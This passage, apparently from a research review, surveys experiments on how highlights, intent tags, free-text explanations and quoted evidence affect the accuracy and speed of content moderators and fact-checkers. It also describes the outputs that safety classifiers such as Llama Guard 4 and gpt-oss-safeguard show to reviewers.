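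The researchers randomised the order in which each moderator saw the displays, which kept practice from seriously distorting the comparison. The tags came first for nine moderators and each of the other displays came first for eight, so a slow start would have counted slightly against the tags. The researchers also rotated the three sets of posts among the displays. The average saving is more reliable than the counts of faster and slower moderators, because each moderator's result combines their response to the tags with the effect of practice.

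Order doesn't fully explain the results, since the moderators who were slower with the rule had seen it either first or last. Each moderator used the tags for only about four hours in total, so the experiment can't show whether the saving would grow with experience or disappear once the display was no longer new.

### No display with plain highlights

Tagged spans show moderators where to look and name the role of each phrase. None of the three displays had highlights without role names, so we can't attribute the saving to the highlighting alone. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need one display that marks the same phrases without naming their roles, and another that lists the roles beside an unmarked post.

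In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested plain highlights with crowd workers. Their 283 participants judged 12 tweets that a classifier had labelled as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. One group saw only the tweet and the label, and another also saw the words that LIME scored as most influential. A third saw a counterfactual, a lightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would label harmless.

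The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between highlights and no explanation, and people took longer with either highlights or counterfactuals than with no explanation. People were right an average of 47.6% of the time with highlights, which is no better than chance, and 46.5% with counterfactuals. The paper reports that this difference is significant, but the published averages are too close together to match the effect size it gives.

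Highlights made the work less unpleasant. On a scale with a 24-point range, negative feelings rose by 1.7 points over the session with highlights and by 3.4 points without them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the few most hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. This may be easier on moderators, but it may also raise the risk of wrong decisions.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) obscured parts of comments rather than highlighting them, by covering the name of the targeted group with a grey box, replacing offensive phrases with milder ones, or doing both. The 80 participants, who played moderators at a fictional news site, were between 75% and 80% accurate whether or not they saw the original wording. The grey box still showed that the comment had a target, and the milder phrase still conveyed a hostile opinion. This suggests that people can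 recognise hate speech without seeing the exact words, from the role each phrase plays, which is the information that tagged spans give.

### Tags for intent and tags for groups

Some tags are more useful than others. *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) compared tags for the writer's intent, such as "derogation" or "threat", with tags for the social group a text mentions. The study recruited 100 people through the crowd-work site Clickworker, and each judged about 63 texts. It had seven settings, including some with random versions of each aid.

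| Shown with the text | Correct decisions | Seconds per text | Usefulness of highlights, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 | |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 31.8 | |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 | |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points over the plain text, while group tags raised it by one. Both kinds of tag mark relevant words, so that alone can't explain the difference. Most readers can already see that a post mentions immigrants or women. They are less likely to be sure whether it attacks those groups, and an intent tag can help them decide.

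Accuracy was about the same with random intent tags as with no tags, which also helps to rule out the idea that any colourful display would improve accuracy. Random shading had, however, helped people judge hotel reviews.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the tags may have revealed the label, since tagging a phrase "derogation" is close to labelling the text "hate speech". People could have done well just by calling every text with an intent tag hateful, and Carvallo and colleagues do not report how accurate that rule would have been. However, the classifier also had the intent tags as part of its input and was right only 70% of the time. People with the tags were nine percentage points more accurate than the classifier (the paper's "12.9%" is the relative improvement), so they probably combined the tags with their own reading of the text.

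The tags seem to have slowed these participants by about six seconds per text, whereas they saved Snapchat's moderators more than a second. Part of the difference may come from the interface, which asked people to rate any highlights. Professionals may also recognise the categories at once, while newcomers have to think about what "animosity" means.

Random probabilities misled participants more easily than random tags did. Participants gave the real probabilities an average confidence rating of 3.08 and the random ones 3.12. They could check a tag against the marked words but had nothing to check a probability against.

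The texts may also have been easier than those in a real queue. Five senior moderators chose them, and the study included only texts on which at least four agreed.

### Abuse without an offensive phrase

Some abusive posts, unlike the refund message with its remark about the office, contain no phrase that a highlighter could usefully mark. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request to "get one of the boys to carry that out" because it is too heavy for the person addressed. No word in the post is offensive. It is sexist because it assumes that women are weak, and the reader has to supply that assumption, so highlighting "boys" and "heavy" would explain very little and highlighting the whole post would explain nothing.

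Classifiers have trouble with such posts too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used SHAP to find the words behind the decisions of commercial moderation services. The services relied too much on words that name identity groups. When they missed hate speech, the words behind the error were often ambiguous or hard to interpret. Implicit hate accounted for about a fifth of the misses examined. Highlighting words in such a post would therefore be least informative when the reviewer most needs help.

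Zhang and colleagues' system, BiasX, instead states the implied meaning in a short free-text explanation. For the post about carrying something heavy, it names women as the targeted group and adds that the post implies they are physically weak. For a harmless post full of swearing, it might note that the writer uses profanity without prejudice.

Zhang and colleagues had 454 crowd workers judge the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Participants chose among four actions, from allowing the post to blocking it. One group saw no explanation, and another saw only the name of the targeted group. A third saw full explanations written by GPT-3.5, and a fourth saw full explanations written by two of the researchers.

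| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Seemingly toxic | Easy | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 15.0 |
| Human | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 14.9 |

Human explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of difficult post but did not improve it on easy ones. Naming the group added four seconds without improving overall accuracy, much like the group tags in Carvallo and colleagues' study. It also made the task feel harder. Of the participants shown the group's name, 56% agreed that the work was mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. Zhang and colleagues think participants spent the extra seconds working out what the name implied, since a word or two takes almost no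 time to read.

GPT-3.5's explanations gave no overall benefit because too many were wrong. Only six of the ten explanations for subtly toxic posts correctly treated the post as toxic. When Zhang and colleagues counted answers simply as toxic or not toxic, people judged 56.4% of these posts correctly with the model's explanations and 64.1% with the human ones, which were always correct. For harmless posts that looked toxic, nine of the model's ten explanations were right, and the gap was smaller: people judged 77.7% correctly with the model's explanations and 80.1% with the human ones.

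One post, "alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", was a joke about people in Alabama marrying their relatives. In GPT-3.5's explanation, it was a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of the people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation and 60% of those who read a correct human explanation.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference in quality. About 77% of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations said the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% for human explanations. GPT-4 classified eight of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly, so better models would probably narrow the accuracy gap.

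The human explanations are also a best case because the researchers who wrote them knew the correct answers. An explanation that says a post contains no prejudice also reveals the label. No group saw the correct label without the reason, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reason. However, people didn't simply copy the answers, since they judged only about 80% of the posts correctly even though every human explanation pointed to the right answer.

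### Good reasons for the wrong label

A free-text explanation can be persuasive whichever label it supports. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue that each of 100 tweets was hateful and also that it was not. In all, 2,400 people rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

Tweets that the dataset labeled as not hateful had an average rating of 3.16 when people saw no explanation. The average was 3.64 when people read an argument that the tweet was hateful, and 2.73 when they read an argument that it wasn't. When they saw both arguments side by side, it was 3.14, almost the same as with no explanation.

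Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict differed from the one other participants reached without an explanation. Each verdict came from only three people, so some would have changed by chance with any new group. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the arguments influenced people.

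Paired arguments also require the reviewer to read both sides. The longer version, in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step, averaged 173 words and changed fewer verdicts than the shorter version, but 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with it never scrolled to the end.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* measures the trade-off more clearly in an experiment on reporting illegal content. The table shows how often people chose the correct category of German law, with 150 people seeing each display.

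| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

From these figures, the single suggestion gives better results overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is uncertain because the 4.7-point difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant. People who saw a single suggestion did worst when it was a near miss, such as the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. Irrelevant suggestions were much less harmful, presumably because people could see that they didn't fit. The tags on the Snapchat posts could mislead in the same way if they marked the right phrase but gave it a plausible but wrong role.

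### Labels that add something new

A label seems to help when it gives reviewers information they don't already have. Snapchat's moderators knew the policy well, so showing them the rule did not make them faster. Crowd workers could see which group a post mentioned, and naming the group hardly affected their accuracy. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, a weak classifier's label did not make people more accurate on toxic comments either. Intent tags and explanations of implied bias, by contrast, added an interpretation that many readers had missed.

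A label can therefore be useful to a new reviewer but redundant to one who has applied the rule for years. A new employee at the company with the refund message may not know that its rules treat hints about a person's location as threats, and could learn this from the rule beside the message. None of the Snapchat moderators were new, so the experiment didn't test whether the rule would help a beginner.

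Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) found in *ComplLLM* that new information doesn't always make people's judgments more accurate. They asked 232 people to judge whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Everyone saw how one demographic group of annotators had labelled the reply. With no other help, people were right 49.8% of the time. When a strong classifier's label was added, they were right 48.2% of the time, although in theory this label was the most informative aid in the study.

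A fourth display named a pattern the annotators might have overlooked, such as "promotes violence", with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. Accuracy rose to 60.9%. Another display also named patterns in the conversation, but they weren't chosen to complement the annotators' label, and it had no effect. The successful display combined a specific label, a passage and a reason, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three mattered most. It probably helped because people could check "promotes violence" against the excerpt, while the label "toxic" alone only gave them a second opinion.

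Even 60.9% may be a poor result, because the annotators' label was right 84.7% of the time across the full test set. If the conversations in the experiment were typical of that set, people would have been right more often by copying the label.

Reviewers need this kind of help for only some of their posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a proposal to automate easy cases and give moderators written reasons for hard ones. The BiasX results fit that division, since explanations took time on easy posts without making people more accurate. Snapchat's moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural context usually left them unsure in their regular work. Moderators need a note explaining what an unfamiliar symbol means, because a highlight only shows them where it is.

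## Experiments on checking factual claims

In fact-checking systems, the label is a verdict on a claim, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the rationale is usually a quotation from a web page or another document. Like a note explaining an unfamiliar symbol to a moderator, the quotation routinely adds information that isn't in the text being classified.

Suppose the refund customer had also written, "Your website promises refunds within five days." Highlighting that sentence would show the employee which claim to check, but not whether it is true. A quotation from the company's refund policy could show whether it is true. Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation cannot help an ideal reader, but their proof covers only explanations computed from the text and the label. A quotation from another source can contain information that even an ideal reader couldn't get from the message.

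One disadvantage of outside evidence is that the employee sees only the quoted part of the policy, whereas they can read the words around a highlight. The quoted page may also be out of date. FEVER's scoring rewards a system for finding the right evidence as well as the right verdict, but finding out how people use that evidence requires experiments with people.

### Quotations with and without a verdict

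The most detailed experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot. The correct labels came from the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
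2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the search results.
4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

The program ran 50 times on each sentence, and the final verdict was the most common one among the correctly formatted outputs. The share of outputs that matched this verdict served as the AI's confidence.

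Over all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters did better. A company would want to send these cases to a person.

The researchers then recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, to rate low-confidence sentences. Everyone could research the sentence online. One group had no other help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The tenth saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table shows how often individual raters in five of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

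| Shown with the sentence | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same with reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper gives two figures for the group without help, 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in the appendix. The 67.3% is consistent with the other two numbers in its row, given that the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences. The 45% in the fourth row comes from the same calculation.

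Search results with quotations were the only aid that significantly raised accuracy. They raised it when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Search results alone had no clear effect, so the AI seems to have helped by choosing the relevant quotations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the AI's verdict was wrong, since an AI can find a good source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

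Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. This overreliance happened even though the screen warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading. Showing the AI's confidence as well did not prevent it. A verdict and confidence score without reasoning also caused overreliance. A verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the study could have missed a moderate drop.

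The evidence of overreliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. With nine aids each compared to no aid, a result as strong as the one for quotations would appear by chance almost one time in five even if none of the aids worked. Quotations also did significantly better than the opposing outputs and a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays.

No group saw a verdict and quotations without the reasoning, which is the closest equivalent to a label with a highlight, so we can't tell whether raters followed wrong verdicts because they saw the verdict or because the AI argued for it.

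In the table, adding reasoning and a verdict to the quotations raises people's accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 19 when the AI is wrong. By a rough calculation, the addition improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right far less often than that on the sentences in this test. The 74% figure is only a guide, because people may respond differently to verdicts on easier sentences.

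Persuasive arguments for a classifier's label are most dangerous on doubtful cases, which matters for any company that lets its classifier settle the easy cases and leaves the rest to employees. In the DeepMind study, using the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and the unaided raters' majority vote on the other 280 gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. When the raters were given quotations, it was 91.3%. Both figures were higher than the AI's own 87.7%, though the researchers picked the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the results a little.

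### Passages or an argument for the answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary kind of checking, where the evidence is in a document the reader could open. In their study, 162 people judged whether answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found, were correct. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible mistakes that the researchers had asked a language model to write.

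All participants saw the AI's answer. One group could check it against the whole article. A second was given only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third only a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

| Support for the answer | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
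| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

Both kinds of support saved time, and the small differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Although 70% of the answers were right, people accepted slightly fewer than that with the paragraphs and far more with the explanations. The explanations led people to accept six in ten of the wrong answers, about three times as many as the paragraphs did.

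By the same calculation, explanations would beat paragraphs only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The match with the DeepMind figure is probably a coincidence, but in both studies an argument for the AI's answer is worth showing only if the AI is fairly accurate.

Part of the overreliance may come from how the researchers set up the explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. A model that looked for mistakes might do better. Still, a classifier that writes reasons for its own label is justifying an answer already given, much like the model in this test.

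The harm occurred mainly with complicated answers. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article. People with paragraphs rejected more of these answers than people with the article did, perhaps because three paragraphs couldn't confirm every part. Irons and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory.

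In an earlier experiment with 80 crowd workers, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared written explanations with a search engine as aids to fact-checking. Here too, people relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced the problem, but did not work significantly better than the search engine.

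That fits the poor result for opposing outputs in the DeepMind study. Those outputs didn't cause overreliance, but they also didn't help when one of them was right. The display contained twice as much text as the next longest one, and raters may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a model trained to do that might help more.

### When people open the evidence

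One experiment seems to contradict these findings. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that written explanations did not significantly change how often people followed an AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and a certainty percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third got only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

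For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong, so each percentage is based on only four claims.

The results are easier to reconcile given that the group without explanations still saw the verdict and a certainty figure. That combination had already caused overreliance in the DeepMind study, so explanations may have added little to it. The explanations also referred to specific parts of the evidence, which participants could check with one click, whereas those who read explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues could not open the article. But access to evidence can't fully explain the difference, because DeepMind's raters could also read the quotations and still followed wrong verdicts when these came with the AI's arguments.

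This experiment shows that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed between 10% and 28% of links to outside sources. The experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance, because every participant could open it.

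Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could name several things.

| Source of information | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% |
| AI's verdict | 41.1% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

Explanations partly replaced reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Skipping a document saves effort if the explanation is accurate, but the reader then can't notice when the explanation misrepresents the document. Participants who compared the explanation with the document sometimes caught the AI's errors.

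The researchers did not name the documents' sources, to avoid bias towards familiar outlets. Some participants tried to guess how reliable a source was, and took statistics as a good sign. A quotation can therefore look more trustworthy just because it contains numbers.

In the pilot study, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false. People often read the evidence provided and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a five-minute limit, partly to make people pay attention to the AI. The wording of the question may therefore affect reliance on the AI as much as the display does. An employee asked "Is this a threat?" might read the message more independently than one asked "Do you agree with the classifier?"

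### Practice, pay and expertise

In a later wave of experiments with the same pool of DeepMind raters, people without help judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score had no significant effect.

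Raters who have learned to find good sources need less help finding them, and they make more correct judgments that a wrong verdict could overturn. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of practice. Anyone in the pool could take part in one or more of the new experiments, and the weaker raters may have stopped signing up. Many raters had also gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks.

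The fullest display can still be useful for a different set of cases. When raters in the later wave judged all 1,918 sentences, most of which the AI got right, those with AI help were more accurate than those without it, but less accurate than the AI alone.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to fully explain overreliance. In one set of tests, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters worked more slowly, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, and those who saw the reasoning and verdict still followed the AI's mistakes. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for those without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

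Professional experience had much the same effect as practice in a study of false news. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with the rating of a simulated AI system, which was wrong about two of the items.

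| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 75% | |
| Crowd workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowd workers improved by nine points, while the journalists hardly changed. The journalists were already much more accurate than the system, so they had little to learn from it. They were also less likely than the crowd workers to follow the system on the two items it got wrong.

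One third of the participants saw only the AI's rating. A second group also saw highlights in the article, which marked passages relevant to its truthfulness and, in a second colour, emotional language. A third group saw the rating with a free-text explanation. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped crowd workers most, because journalists were significantly more accurate than crowd workers with highlights, but no longer so with explanations. But each comparison included only eight to ten journalists, so a remaining gap could easily have been statistically insignificant. Crowd workers reported more trust in the AI with either highlights or explanations than with the rating alone.

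The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of an explanation's form from the effect of its content. The highlights could only mark sentences in the article, and a false article doesn't usually contain the proof that it is false. The free-text explanations could include facts from elsewhere, including the findings of fact-checking websites. People produced both the highlights and the explanations, so the study provides little evidence about how well machine-generated versions would work.

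Experts can answer questions much more accurately with help from an AI that has knowledge they lack. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its own. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

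Teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not vary the explanations, so the citations may not be the cause, since an AI that cites clues well may also be right more often. Players were drawn to superficial features such as quotation marks and wording similar to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Citing evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both the players' choices and the AI's correctness. Confidence scores were nearly useless, and decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

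These players became better at using the AI with practice. When their two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% by the end. The rounds covered different topics, so differences between the questions may explain some of this change. But as they played, the teams could see which systems had been right, and they used that to choose their AI teammates.

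Practice therefore seems to reduce how much help people need from the AI, and it may also teach them when to listen to it. An employee who has read threats for years probably resembles the journalists when a threat is in plain words, but may be closer to the quiz players when a message uses a code or slang the employee has never seen.

### Evidence inside the text

Among the fact-checking studies, *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to showing a label with a highlight, though it used ordinary questions about a passage. Its system answers each question and highlights the part of the passage that supports the answer. Like a select-then-predict model, it works out the answer from the highlighted part alone.

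A selected sentence often depends on something said earlier. Eisenstein and colleagues use a method they call markup-and-mask, which adds the missing context in square brackets before selecting the sentence. In one passage, the sentence that answers "What is the name of the person who revived Eshmun?" mentions only "the grieving goddess", so the system inserts "[Astarte]". In a long complaint that ended "I know where it is", such a system could add "[your office]", so the employee would not have to search for what "it" means.

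The experiment tested the highlights on 470 questions, half of which the system had answered wrongly. Raters saw the question, the whole passage and the system's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. One group saw no highlights, another saw highlights, and a third saw highlights and bracketed notes. Raters worked through five questions at a time.

| Display | Time for five questions | Odds of a correct judgment |
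|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 322 seconds (median) | |
| With highlights | 21.2 seconds less | 27% higher |
| With highlights and notes | 36.2 seconds less | 17% higher |

The odds are calculated from the published statistical model. If raters had been right 75% of the time without highlights, 27% higher odds would mean being right about 79% of the time. The differences between the two highlighted displays could be due to chance.

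As in the film-genre experiment, half the answers were wrong, so people can't have become more accurate just by accepting more of them. But the study used only questions where the system's answer from the selected part matched a similar model's answer from the whole passage. Highlights that miss the basis for the answer might not help. Everyone also saw the system's answer, so the study measures what a highlight adds to a label but doesn't show what the label contributed.

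The time saving of 7% to 11% is similar to the 7.4% that tagged spans saved Snapchat's moderators, and the retrieved paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues saved more. DeepMind's raters, by contrast, took longer with every aid, probably because search results gave them more to read, while a highlight shortens a text that people would have to read anyway. They took longest with search results alone, and the researchers suggest that quotations may have led raters to visit more of the linked pages. A highlight can therefore save an employee reading a four-page complaint more time than DeepMind's results would suggest.

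The accuracy results apply less well to labels such as "threat". A reader can check an extracted location by seeing whether it matches the paragraph, but an employee checking the label "threat" also has to decide whether the passage meets the company's definition, which a highlight can't show.

It is also harder to hide the label in a threat inbox. A quotation can support or contradict a claim, so showing one doesn't reveal the verdict, but a highlight that appears only on flagged messages reveals the label. To copy DeepMind's display, the company would have to send the employee some unflagged messages too, and mark the most relevant passage in every message. Lai and Tan's readers got little help from highlights without a label, but they didn't know what a fake review looks like, whereas most people can recognise a threat once they have found it.

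Some of the employee's questions are factual, such as whether the company owes this customer a refund. For those, the company could copy DeepMind's display directly by showing the relevant lines of the order record beside the message, without an AI's verdict on who is right.

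## What working systems show their reviewers

A company that buys or downloads a threat classifier can show its reviewers only what that classifier returns. Developers' documents describe these outputs in detail, but they are weak evidence of which display works best. Two products usually differ in their model, policy and users as well as their display, and developers rarely publish how accurate reviewers are when using them.

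Even figures on the classifier's own performance can be scarce. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome OpenAI's decision to publish test results for a classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse. They call this rare in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers. The results don't cover the decisions of people who use the classifier.

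### Codes and reasons from safety classifiers

Many recent classifiers check what users type to a chatbot, what the chatbot answers, or both. Another program blocks whatever the classifier flags, often with no person involved. Classifier mistakes block harmless requests or let harmful answers through.

Meta designed Llama Guard 4, its latest model of this kind, for such use. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the first line of output reads "safe" or "unsafe" and that, if the text is unsafe, a second line lists codes for the categories it violates. The refund message would probably get the code S2, for non-violent crimes. The model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, includes threats and intimidation in S2, but also fraud, arson and hacking. A program can block a text based on the code alone, but an employee with a four-page complaint marked "S2" wouldn't know whether to look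 for a threat or a scam.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a text and a policy written by the developer, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The developer chooses how much of this output to display, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests three formats. The table applies them to the refund message, with an invented policy and outputs.

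| Model and format | Output |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | unsafe, S2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, yes or no | 1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with rule | Violation, rule T2.b |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with reason | Violation, rule T2.b, high confidence. "The writer hints at a visit to the office if the refund is late." |

None of these outputs marks a passage. OpenAI's sample reason for a different post is that it "compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing". A reviewer could probably find the comparison from that description, but would have to search for it. Since developers specify the output, they could also request a quotation and have a program check it against the text.

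OpenAI's user guide recommends that the model decide first, then justify the decision in a sentence or two, preferably citing rule numbers. The guide presents this as a way to make the model reason more carefully and suggests that the explanations can reduce the mental load on moderators, but it gives no measurements of either effect. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the longer reasoning behind an answer can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, adds that this raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users.

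An employee whose job is reading threats might count as a safety practitioner, but may not suspect that a confidently cited rule doesn't exist. A program could catch that by looking up the rule number, but it couldn't show whether the rule affected the decision, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the classifier reached its decision.

On difficult tasks, many of the labels that come with these reasons are also wrong. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Such a classifier is also faster and cheaper, so OpenAI uses small ones to select the texts that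 its internal reasoning model then examines. A company that copied this arrangement would get written reasons only for the texts that the first classifier selected.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a model that can return a verdict alone, a verdict with categories, or a verdict after a passage of reasoning. NVIDIA published scores with and without reasoning for nine tests that use custom policies. Reasoning raised five scores, lowered three and left one unchanged, and the average was 0.85 either way. The largest gain was on a game development policy, from 0.72 to 0.83, and the largest loss was on a film production policy, from 0.86 to 0.73. These scores are little evidence that asking for reasons generally makes a classifier more accurate, although the effect may differ for OpenAI's model.

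NVIDIA's sample reasoning would not help a reviewer much. It concerns a user's question about which supplements might lower cholesterol. It mentions that the policy allows general health advice, but most of it is about which lines the model's answer should contain. Developers may pass such text on unedited. *nemotron content safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a tool that connects developers to many classifiers, covers an earlier NVIDIA model. The tool copies everything the model generates, including any reasoning, into a field called "explanation". It supplies no score or spans for this model, so a review screen built on its output could display the text but would have no spans to highlight.

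*Shieldstral* (2026) introduces a model that gives a single score in answer to a question the operator writes, such as whether a message threatens someone. A company can define its own category by writing the question.

### Labels and rules on content platforms

On a content platform, a false alarm can hide a harmless post or lead to someone losing their account, while a miss leaves abuse in public view. Platforms often divide moderation between software and people. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, software assigns six of the moderation service's nine main labels, mostly for sexual or graphic images. Human moderators assign the other three: "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

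The software starts with a commercial image classifier that returns 128 scores, and Bluesky's rules compare some of them with fixed thresholds. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the label "self-harm". Scores suit this kind of automatic rule, but they would be a poor explanation for a moderator deciding whether a remark is a threat.

Majumdar and colleagues also labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts themselves and compared their decisions with those of the moderation service and several models. All the models in the table had Bluesky's policy in their instructions.

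| | Flags that were right | Unsafe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's moderation service | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so a single post changes the last column by almost four points. The differences in the first column are still large enough to matter for a review queue. A moderator reviewing Shieldstral's flags would have to reject about 13 of every 14 and would mainly need help doing so quickly.

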